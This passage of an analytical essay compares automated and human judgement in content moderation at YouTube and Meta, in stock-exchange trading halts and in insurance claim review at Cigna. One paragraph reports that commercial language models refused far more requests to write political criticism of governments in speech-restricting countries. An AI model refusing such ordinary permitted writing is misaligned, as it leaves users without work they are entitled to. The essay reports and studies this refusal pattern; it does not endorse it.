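Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, writing for three rights organisations, describe platforms removing satire, Kurdish activism and footage of the wars in Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. Removing such footage can mean losing evidence. TIME reports that in 2017 the International Criminal Court issued a war crimes indictment based on videos from Libya posted on social media.

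Coded language is a way of gaming the rules. A dealer who learns that software blocks one emoji can switch to another, much as the claimant split her moving bill. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that language models classify posts using a distorted picture of past usage, while meanings keep changing. That is a reason to update the models often, but human moderators will also miss a new code they haven't seen before.

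People can't always tell what a slur means from the text either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied three slurs that some members of the groups they target now use themselves. They asked 21 people from those groups to label posts, with 100 posts for each slur. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the readers' agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21. On whether to report a post as hate speech, it was 0.18 when they assumed the author belonged to the group and 0.15 when they assumed the opposite. Perspective API, an automated scorer, matched their judgements poorly, but no scorer could have matched all of them because the readers disagreed with each other. The sample was small, and the readers were recruited through organisations for people who work in AI and had no training for the task. Even so, a moderator who sees only the text would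 probably have trouble with the same posts.

Moderation software also has less training data in some languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites AfriHate, a collection of abusive posts in fifteen African languages, on which models' accuracy depended heavily on the language. The AfriHate paper also notes cases in poorer countries where platforms either failed to moderate at all or removed posts because of a keyword taken out of context.

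### YouTube without its moderators

In mid-March 2020, Facebook, Google and Twitter sent their moderators home because of the pandemic and relied more on software. More than 30,000 people had been doing this work (Scott and Kayali, 2020, *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content*). Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because the companies withdrew the moderators for a reason unrelated to how well the software worked.

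Suppose YouTube's software flags 100 videos, of which 60 break the rules. Moderators can watch all 100 and remove the 60. Without moderators, YouTube could remove all 100, including 40 by mistake. Or it could remove only the 30 with the highest scores, perhaps including two that break no rules, and leave up 32 that do. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes this choice and says the company decided to remove more. The removal figures in this table come from Tubefilter, and the appeal and reinstatement figures come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* (2020).

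| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

YouTube deliberately accepted more wrongful removals, especially in violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. A company that lowers the score needed for removal will make more mistakes even if its software hasn't changed, so it doesn't follow that software made twice as many mistakes per video as people did.

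YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, so it may have reinstated videos that it would otherwise have reviewed later or not at all. In most cases it stopped giving strikes, the penalties that can close a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, so creators had less reason to appeal. Appeals had also been rising before the moderators left. In the last quarter of 2019 YouTube removed 5.9 million videos, received 109,000 appeals and reinstated 24,000 videos, according to Tubefilter (2020). In the next quarter appeals rose by about half, while removals hardly changed.

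We therefore can't tell from these figures how much less accurate the software was than the moderators. YouTube removed about 5.3 million more videos than in the previous quarter and reinstated about 120,000 more, but we don't know how many of the other removals were mistakes. YouTube's account of how moderation normally works is better evidence of what moderators contribute. Every quarter, they clear millions of videos that the software has wrongly flagged. The software could not have corrected these false positives by itself, and without moderators YouTube could avoid them only by leaving more harmful videos up.

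Removing videos quickly has benefits too. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube still brought moderators back within months. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said they were needed for more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment.

### Harms that Facebook and Instagram acted on less

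Facebook's and Instagram's figures differ by type of harm. The first two columns come mainly from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) and Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*. The third comes from Rosen's November report, which also slightly revised some of the second-quarter figures.

| Posts and other content acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
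|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Instagram: hate speech | 809,000 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
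| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Instagram's action on suicide and self-injury content fell by almost four-fifths and then recovered completely. Rosen blames the fall on the shortage of reviewers. The recovery came as some reviewers returned, but the company was also improving its software, so either or both could have caused it. On Facebook, action on this content fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 pieces. It had already dropped from 5 million to 1.7 million in the previous quarter, when moderators were at work most of the time, so the later fall is weaker evidence that the shortage of reviewers reduced enforcement.

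Rosen explains that people review this kind of content and help improve the software that removes identical or near-identical copies. Once a moderator identifies a new image, the software can find thousands of copies. The million or so missing actions on Instagram may therefore reflect far fewer missing human decisions. The software also repeated a decision about the Colombian cartoon across many posts, but that decision was wrong.

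By contrast, Facebook acted on more than twice as many hate speech posts as before, after expanding its automated detection in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improving it in English. The software found 95% of those posts before any user reported them, up from 89%. Coverage probably improved, but the figures don't show how many of the removals were correct.

Facebook needed estimates of prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules, to learn whether the shortage of reviewers had exposed users to more harmful material. Because of the shortage, it put removing harmful content ahead of measuring it that quarter, and could not calculate prevalence for violent content or adult nudity.

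Appeals did not help either, because Facebook had almost stopped offering them, though it restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorism and 135,000 it had removed as organised hate without an appeal. Scott and Kayali report that Syrian activists lost scores of accounts overnight. In France, campaigners counted over 40% more hate speech on Twitter and said the company had removed less than 12% of it. The campaigners chose what to count, but their reports fit the platforms' own figures, with more wrongful removals in some areas and more harmful posts left up in others.

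Moderators had been making mistakes too. PEN America reports that Facebook apologised in June 2020 for automated blocking of #blacklivesmatter posts on Instagram and, two days later, for having blocked #sikh for months, apparently because of human error.

There is also evidence that automated removal improves behaviour. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments. It compared comments scoring just above and just below the threshold at which software steps in, since these should be much alike. In threads of 20 comments or fewer, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people in the thread. Hiding comments had little effect. A moderator who reached the comment the next day might have made a better decision, but too late to stop the argument.

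### Networks whose posts break no rule

Some deception cannot be detected from a single post. Suppose thirty accounts with different names and faces praise the same candidate. Anyone may praise a candidate, so a moderator who reads the posts one at a time should leave them all up. But if one office runs all thirty accounts, it is deceiving readers about how many people hold that opinion. Platforms prohibit this whatever the posts say.

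Investigators start from a lead, such as a tip or a group of accounts created on the same day. They look for shared phone numbers, internet addresses, page administrators and working hours, and compare the accounts with websites and profiles elsewhere. They can choose which accounts to examine and what evidence to seek, which ordinary moderators usually can't.

In September 2020 Facebook announced that it had removed 13 accounts and two pages connected with Peace Data, a website that posed as an independent news outlet. Facebook linked the operation to people who had worked with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation known for covert political campaigns. Peace Data had hired real freelance journalists, who didn't know who was behind it, and invented editors with computer-generated faces. Many of its articles were ordinary political commentary. Facebook began its investigation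 after the FBI shared information about the network's activity outside the platform, which a classifier scoring the articles would not have had.

The Peace Data operation was small, with about 14,000 followers, and this one case can't show how many networks investigators miss. Software could find some of those networks by comparing millions of accounts for shared addresses or identical wording, as it can with benefit claims that share a bank account. Here, though, the lead came from people outside the company.

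### Meta's replacement of reviewers in 2026

In 2020, moderation software mostly compared files and scored posts. Platforms can now use a large language model as a judge that reads a written policy and applies it to a post, along with the caption and replies. Meta has already used such models to take posts out of moderators' queues when it was sure the posts broke no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

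Meta (2026) announced in March 2026 that it would extend more advanced AI across its platforms and rely less on the outside contractors who supply many of its moderators. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by June Meta was saying AI did half of its content review. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says Meta wants that share to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

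Meta's case is strongest on scams and impersonation. It says early tests of the new systems found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that none of its review teams had caught, although it doesn't say how hard the teams had been looking for these scams. The systems also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

In one of Meta's examples, someone logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. A human reviewer might have thought each change harmless, but the software identified the combination as a takeover. Meta also says that its systems now work in the languages of 98% of people online; they previously covered about 80 languages.

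Meta later gave broader figures, saying that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. In its published statements, Meta doesn't say how many posts it tested, how it chose them, what languages they were in or who decided which answers were right.

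In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the Guardian report quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Another said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a difficult case. These employees see the failures directly, but they mainly see cases that have gone wrong, and their colleagues have been losing their jobs. The job cuts may also have caused some of the problems they attribute to AI.

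Counts by outside groups have similar limits. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The increase could come from more takedowns, more people reporting them, or both.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them. Rodney sent identity documents and messaged Meta staff, without success until the New York Times intervened. Meta says its older tools banned all five accounts the newspaper raised, so those cases are not evidence against the language models. They do show why an appeal needs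 a person who can find out what happened to the account. Meta said in March that people would continue to play a key role in such appeals.

### How both accounts could be true

Suppose that human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 in widely used languages and 100 in the rest.

| | Human reviewers' mistakes | AI's mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 900 | 720 | 20% fewer |
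| Other languages | 100 | 150 | 50% more |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | 13% fewer |

Meta's average and its employees' complaint would then both be right. The numbers in this example are invented and the real pattern may be different, but the 13% figure doesn't rule this pattern out. An average across all posts could also hide a similar problem with satire or war news.

Meta reported at least 36.5 million false positives on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. Even if the 13% improvement applied to all of them, almost 32 million would remain.

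Meta or an outside auditor could settle the dispute by auditing a random sample of posts in each language. The language model and ordinary moderators would judge the same posts separately. A panel of native speakers would then decide each case without knowing which judgments came from the model and which from the moderators. The panel would have more time and could ask posters what they meant. The results should list the mistakes that only the model made and those that only the moderators made, for each language and type of content. Meta has published examples of what its AI caught and its teams missed, but none of what its teams caught and its AI missed.

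The panel's disagreements also matter, since Chance and colleagues found so many. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of moderation on Reddit, tests language models separately on cases that moderators disputed and cases they didn't. A model could do very well on easy posts and still have trouble with the ones that most need human review.

The test would also need repeating. The Decoder reports that Meta trained its models on reviewers' past decisions, so the models may miss the same things the reviewers missed, and a company with fewer reviewers will have fewer new decisions to train on. Meta also recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and results for one model may not apply to another.

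The Oversight Board has asked for much of this evidence. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, in March, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and less distressing work for moderators. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including those from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and to show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also called for regular audits of actual performance and for independent oversight.

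In June the Oversight Board upheld Meta's permanent ban on an Instagram account that had threatened a journalist, but criticised how the company handles such bans. It asked Meta to tell users when AI is involved in a decision (LatestLY, *Meta Oversight Board criticises opaque account suspension process*) and to prioritise human review in borderline cases (Particle.news, *Oversight Board upholds Instagram ban*, 2026).

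For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten commercial language models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about countries that don't. The test didn't measure moderation directly, and a model that won't write a protest flyer might still leave one up when moderating posts. But the gap is a reason to compare a moderation system's decisions on political posts country by country.

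In October the Oversight Board announced a study of moderation by language models (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). It has asked the public how such systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a post to a person, and how to audit them. The Board will draw on confidential early access to Meta's new system, so it may not be able to publish everything it learns.

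## Trading halts called by rule and by judgement

A stock exchange has seconds to stop a bad trade and rarely cancels one afterwards, whereas YouTube can restore a video a week after removing it by mistake. Exchanges therefore use software to halt trading when prices move too far or too fast. Exchange staff and regulators can also halt trading for reasons that don't show in the price.

### Automatic halts in the United States

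US markets have two main kinds of automatic halt, often called circuit breakers. One stops the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies' shares, falls far enough below its previous close. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, sets out the thresholds in its investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, they would work like this:

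| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

These halts are rare. The 7% threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

The other kind pauses a single share or fund. Software averages the trade prices from the past five minutes and sets a band around that average. The band is 5% either side for large companies and heavily traded funds, 10% for most others, and wider for shares priced at $3 or less. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the committee that runs this "limit up-limit down" system, gives the example of a large company's share averaging $25, which nobody may trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the best bid rises to $26.25, or the lowest asking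 price falls to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. If nobody accepts or cancels the order in that time, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

In 2025 the software started 97,195 countdowns, which led to 10,763 pauses (about 43 a day), up from 8,787 in 2024. The committee saw no need to recalibrate the bands, but its report does not include an assessment of how many pauses were warranted, so it gives no false-positive rate.

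### Halts that officials decide

Suppose a drug company plans to announce at 11 a.m. that its main trial has failed. The share price hasn't moved, so no price band would stop trading. But *Why can't I trade?* (Marshall, Rogers and Zechman, 2017) explains that the company must warn its exchange at least ten minutes before the announcement. Exchange staff then decide whether the news is important enough to halt trading and give investors time to read it. If they call a halt, all other US markets must stop trading the share too. Staff also watch newswires and unusual trading, and can halt a share while they wait for a company to answer their questions.

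Officials may also suspect that someone is manipulating the price. *A Two-Stage Non Discretionary Trading Suspension Mechanism* (Anolli and Petrella, 2008) distinguishes manipulation outside the market, such as spreading false reports, from manipulation inside it, such as placing orders meant to mislead other traders. Either can justify a discretionary halt.

Regulators have similar powers. The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days if it believes investors need protection. Spain's regulator can suspend a share for as long as it thinks necessary.

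### Why a predictable halt can speed up a fall

In 1995 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam compared the two approaches in *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade*. A price rule responds only to the size of a move, but a 10% fall might be a sensible response to bad news or a sign that one large seller has found hardly any buyers. As Kim, Yagüe and Yang summarise his argument in *Trading Halts or Price Limits* (2003), officials should be better at choosing when to halt because they can also consider how volatile the share is and how easily people can trade it.

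*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) had already analysed another problem caused by predictability. Suppose Grace, a fund manager, holds a share that was worth $100 this morning, and trading will halt if it falls to $90.

1. The price falls to $92. Grace had planned to sell tomorrow, at whatever price she could get.
2. She realises that a halt could trap her, so she sells today.
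3. Other holders reason the same way, and their sales push the price to $90.
4. Trading halts, although the price might have settled at $92 if nobody had feared a halt.

Economists call this the magnet effect. If officials call halts by judgement, Grace doesn't know which price would trigger one and has less reason to hurry. She might still sell early if she thinks the officials are getting nervous.

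The evidence that prices accelerate as they near a price limit is mixed. Anolli and Petrella cite a study of Taiwan's stock exchange that found clear acceleration towards the upper limit, but less clear acceleration towards the lower one.

Some traders may instead trade less to avoid triggering a halt. *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies* (Subrahmanyam, 1997) models this behaviour among traders with private information and finds that it can raise trading costs for small investors. Like the claimant who split her moving bill, these traders stay below a threshold they know about.

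Kim and colleagues note that the economist Lester Telser argued in 1981, without a formal model, that price limits were better than discretionary halts because investors could foresee the limits.

### Regulators' halts and price limits in Spain

Spain used both methods at once, so Kim and colleagues could compare them using data from January 1998 to April 2001. The regulator suspended individual shares at its discretion, usually because of news such as a possible takeover. A price limit also stopped any share from trading more than 15% above or below its previous close, but trading within the limit could continue.

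The study compared the ten trading days before each event with the ten days after.

| | 66 halts by the regulator | 160 price-limit hits |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between buying and selling prices | Fell from 0.50% to 0.41% | Rose from 1.11% to 1.21% |
| Volatility | No significant change | Rose |
| Price after the event | Adjusted as soon as trading resumed | Overshot after rises, but not after falls |

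The discretionary halts did better on all three measures. A narrower gap between buying and selling prices makes trading cheaper and suggests traders are less worried about trading with someone better informed. The advantage was less clear from day to day, since volatility peaked the day after a halt before subsiding.

The halted companies were also much larger, with an average market value of €5.4 billion, compared with €1.5 billion for those that hit a limit. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on companies that had experienced both and found similar results, though the statistical support was weaker, with only 26 halts and 30 limit hits.

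A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the two methods differed in more than who made the decision. The regulator's halts lasted nearly five hours on average, companies had to release information during them, and trading resumed with an auction that gathered everyone's orders. A price limit involved none of this. In addition, eight of the 66 halts weren't discretionary, because the law required a suspension whenever someone made a formal takeover bid.

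The auction alone may explain part of the gap. Italy's exchange halted trading automatically for five minutes when a share hit its price limit, and held an auction if the share hit a limit again. A price rule triggered both kinds of halt, but Anolli and Petrella found that volatility was lower after the halts that ended in an auction.

In a 1990 laboratory experiment by Coursey and Dyl, by contrast, prices adjusted to news fastest with no restrictions, more slowly with price limits and most slowly with halts. But all the participants already had the same information, so a halt could not reveal anything new. Spain's results are therefore good evidence for halting trading while a company explains itself, but weaker evidence that officials choose the right moments to halt it.

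### Whose interests exchange staff follow

Marshall and colleagues studied how exchanges choose when to halt trading, using halts on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq between 2012 and 2015. According to the paper's later version, *Why can’t I trade?* (2018), halts reflected the preferences of an exchange's constituents, including its listed companies and investors, as well as its stated aims of limiting volatility and preventing trades at unreliable prices.

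Exchanges were less likely to halt a share for good news than for bad news, although the official guidance treats both alike. The earlier draft found preliminary signs that this difference was larger for halts called before a sharp price move, where staff have more discretion. One good reason to treat bad news differently is that a falling price can force investors who bought with borrowed money to sell, which pushes the price down further.

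The study also found that halts were less likely at companies whose chief executives traded their own shares opportunistically. This is harder to defend, because investors in such companies would seem to need more protection. The study doesn't establish that anyone favoured these executives.

Marshall and colleagues also estimated how much of each exchange's behaviour their data could not explain. Where this unexplained discretion was greater, prices moved less during the halt and reversed more afterwards, so the halts seemed less effective. Staff may have had information missing from the data, such as what a company had told them by phone, but if they had used it well, their halts should have worked better than the others.

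### The morning of 24 August 2015

Automatic trading halts worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when share prices plunged as the US market opened. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the main findings of a study by SEC staff. SPY, the most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500, opened at 9:30 at 5.2% below its previous close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it had climbed back above its opening price.

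Software paused trading 1,278 times that day, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. According to SEC figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. The other 220 were in ordinary shares and other securities. About 80% of exchange-traded products did not pause at all.

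Other SEC work gives similar figures. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, counted only exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and found that 302 of 1,569 (19%) had paused. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 ETFs. Its detailed figures show that 90 of them paused, 50 of those more than four times and one 11 times. The covering memo mistakenly gives 90 as the number that did not pause.

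The price of a fund should stay close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning they had trouble valuing the shares. The NYSE uses staff as well as software to open stocks on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks. Many funds then fell far below the value of their holdings. Late openings can't fully explain these falls, because a fund that held only Nasdaq shares, which had opened on time, also fell sharply.

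The pauses then slowed the recovery. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) notes that about 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. The software treated a fund returning to its proper value the same as one rising sharply for no reason. FA Magazine's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that separate, narrow price bands that NYSE Arca used after halts also slowed the rebound and may have caused further delays.

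Trading in IVV, an S&P 500 fund, paused twice. Between the pauses, the gap between its buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times its usual size. SPY, which follows the same index, did not pause and stayed fairly close to the price of S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index later. Anyone comparing the two funds could have seen that the problem was with the trading in IVV and not with the 500 companies. Software could also have made this comparison, and much faster, but the price bands applied to each fund separately.

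The market-wide halt had the opposite problem: it didn't trigger when it probably should have under its own rule. The index provider used prices from each company's main listing exchange, so for NYSE companies that hadn't opened, it used Friday's closing prices. The official index therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%, while the SEC's calculation from live prices put the loss on SPY's holdings at 8%. An up-to-date index would probably have crossed the 7% threshold and halted the market. It isn't clear that a halt would have helped, because prices recovered within minutes.

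A later amendment to the exchanges' rules aimed to prevent repeated pauses by giving each share's main exchange control of its reopening, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (2017).

### Small companies promoted on social media

The price bands worked badly in August 2015 for reasons that did not require anyone to cheat. Since September 2025, the SEC has suspended trading in 14 Asia-based companies because it suspected that people were using social media to push up their share prices. Most were microcaps (small companies) with US listings.

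The usual scheme is a pump and dump. Promoters buy shares cheaply in a little-known company, then recommend it online, sometimes in private chat groups where they pose as investment advisers. Followers buy, the price rises, and the promoters sell to them. A company with few shares available to the public suits the scheme because modest buying can move the price a long way.

QMMM, a Hong Kong advertising company listed on Nasdaq, had risen 959% within weeks when the SEC suspended its shares in late September 2025. Price bands can't prevent a rise like this because they move with the price. A share that rises 17% a day will gain about 950% in fifteen trading days. If each day's rise were spread evenly over the day, the price would never come near the edge of a 10% band based on the previous five minutes. A faster rise would cause pauses, but after each one trading would resume with a new band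 around a higher price.

Software could easily flag any share that rises 959%, and an exchange could write a rule to halt trading at that point. But the rule would also halt trading in a small drug company that had just cured a disease. QMMM's rise had a possible explanation too, because the company had announced a plan to buy cryptocurrency and other companies' shares had jumped that year after similar announcements.

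The SEC's decision depended on what had caused the rise. In its order, it cited social media recommendations by unknown people that appeared designed to inflate the price and trading volume. Those messages are not in the trading record, so to connect them with the price, someone has to find them, judge whether they are part of a campaign, and compare their timing with the trades. Monitoring software may well have helped with this, and victims' complaints may have too.

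These cases are good evidence that people can act on a kind of gaming that price rules don't address, but much weaker evidence of how well people detect it. A suspension requires only suspicion, so some of the 14 companies could be false positives. The SEC's order did not accuse QMMM of promoting its own shares. There is also no random audit of other small companies to show how many promotions the SEC missed.

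The SEC also acted late, suspending trading in QMMM after many investors had already bought at inflated prices. The suspension left them unable to sell. A suspension can protect people who haven't bought yet, but it doesn't return money to those who have.

### Nasdaq's power to refuse a listing

An exchange can avoid this problem by keeping likely targets from listing. Nasdaq has long had minimum requirements for new companies, such as the value of the shares available to the public. In September 2025 it proposed raising some of them, including a $25 million minimum for share sales by companies operating mainly in China. A promoter can plan around such a minimum, perhaps by arranging for friendly investors to buy the shares.

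In December 2025 Nasdaq gained a broader power, with the SEC's approval, to refuse to list a company that meets every listing requirement if it thinks the shares would be open to manipulation. It may consider where the company is based and whether US shareholders could enforce their rights there, who controls it, how widely it will distribute its shares, and how experienced its managers are. It can also consider the record of the company's auditors, underwriters and other advisers, including whether the shares of companies they previously helped bring to market soared and then collapsed.

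The main objection is that companies can't predict the result. A company may spend a year and several million dollars preparing to list, satisfy every published requirement and still be turned away. The reason may be its choice of adviser or the country where it is based, even if it has done nothing wrong. Nasdaq has published the factors it considers but not their weights, so two similar companies could receive different answers. A refused company can ask for a review, but it will struggle to prove that nobody would have manipulated its shares.

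Some of this unpredictability is useful, because a promoter who doesn't know the exact test can't design a company to pass it. But honest companies face the same uncertainty, and many will have less experience dealing with it. Nasdaq also earns fees from the companies it lists, which gives it a reason to use the power sparingly. Given the findings of Marshall and colleagues on halts, it is reasonable to worry about whose interests will guide these decisions.

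It will be difficult to tell whether Nasdaq's power to refuse companies works, because nobody can observe how a refused company's shares would have traded on Nasdaq. This is the selective labels problem again. Nasdaq could at least publish its reasons and track what happens to refused companies that list elsewhere.

### Nickel in March 2022

Staff at the London Metal Exchange (LME) made poor use of their discretion over an automatic control during a crisis in the nickel market. The control was a set of price bands that rejected orders too far from the current price. Like the US bands, they moved with the market and could slow a rise without preventing it.

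Nickel prices had been climbing since Russia invaded Ukraine. Traders who had bet on a fall, including a large Chinese producer, faced huge losses and had to buy nickel to limit them, which pushed the price up further. In the early hours of 8 March 2022, it more than doubled to over $100,000 a tonne.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, fined the LME £9.2 million in March 2025 for failings in its systems and controls. The FCA found that only relatively junior staff were on duty during those hours. They had not been trained to recognise a disorderly market and did not alert senior managers properly. As the price rose, they widened the bands and then suspended them, which allowed it to rise faster.

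Rejected orders can mean that a band is too narrow for a busy market. Widening it may be sensible in ordinary conditions, but here the rejections were a warning. The staff could override the software but did not know enough to do so safely. The market would probably have been more orderly if they had left the bands alone, though nobody knows how high the price would have gone.

Senior managers also had to use their judgement that morning when they suspended the nickel market at 8:15 a.m. and cancelled the day's trades, worth about $12 billion. Traders who lost their profits sued, and the English courts ruled that the LME had acted lawfully. That ruling does not settle whether cancelling the trades was the best choice. A halt several hours earlier would have left far fewer trades to cancel.

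### What happens too fast for people

For hours, somebody could have called the LME's managers, but the US price bands allow only 15 seconds, which is too short for an official to phone a company or even read its latest announcement. There are also too many countdowns for officials to review each one. In 2025 there were 97,195, about one for every minute the market was open, and they come in bursts.

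People therefore can't decide whether to begin a pause of this kind. They can also do little during the pause on a morning like 24 August 2015, when trading in hundreds of funds stopped within a short time. On a quiet day, five minutes may be long enough to check whether a company has published news, and an exchange can follow the pause with a longer halt if staff need answers. The median halt in the sample that Marshall and colleagues studied lasted just under seven minutes, but some very long halts raised the average to about 100 minutes. Tracing a social media campaign takes days or longer, so a typical halt is too short for it.

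Longer trading hours will make it harder to have experienced staff available. US exchanges planned to start trading overnight in December 2026, and the LULD committee has been preparing price bands for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. If those bands reject orders, the exchanges will need someone on duty who can tell whether the bands are too narrow or the market is in trouble.

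## Conditions under which human review fails

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, were qualified to decide claims, unlike the untrained staff at the London Metal Exchange. But according to former colleagues, the doctors refused many claims without opening the patient's file.

### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, ProPublica described a Cigna system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). Cigna had listed the illnesses for which it would pay for certain tests and treatments, and software checked each claim against the list. Claims that didn't match went to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these refusals in batches, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

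Company records showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months, or roughly 3,000 per working day.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test for bone pain. It confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

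Before Cigna used PxDx on these small claims, it paid many of them without looking at them, because a review cost more than the bill. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for one nerve test, and estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead it to refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. Some of those tests may have been unnecessary, and comparing codes is a reasonable way to find claims to review. But nobody has published a random audit of the refusals, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so we don't know how many refusals were wrong.

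Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company said that the review takes place after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal, and that PxDx uses neither AI nor an algorithm. Cigna (2025) again denied in court that PxDx uses an algorithm. Software that checks codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but what the doctors did with its results matters more.

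Patients sued in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says its doctors saw the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another.

The main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. The judge found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. He let the other three plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to members. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and he held that an algorithm could not make that decision just because "a medical director pushes the button".

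At that stage the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors spent on each claim. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to continue arguing until March 2027 over whether the case could proceed as a class action.

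### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Reviewers at the Dutch childcare benefits office had a different problem. About 583,000 households were receiving childcare benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the country's data protection authority, investigated. From 2013 to 2019, the office used a risk model each month to score new applications and changes to existing ones. The highest-scoring cases went to staff, who made every decision about entitlement. The office withheld payment until they decided.

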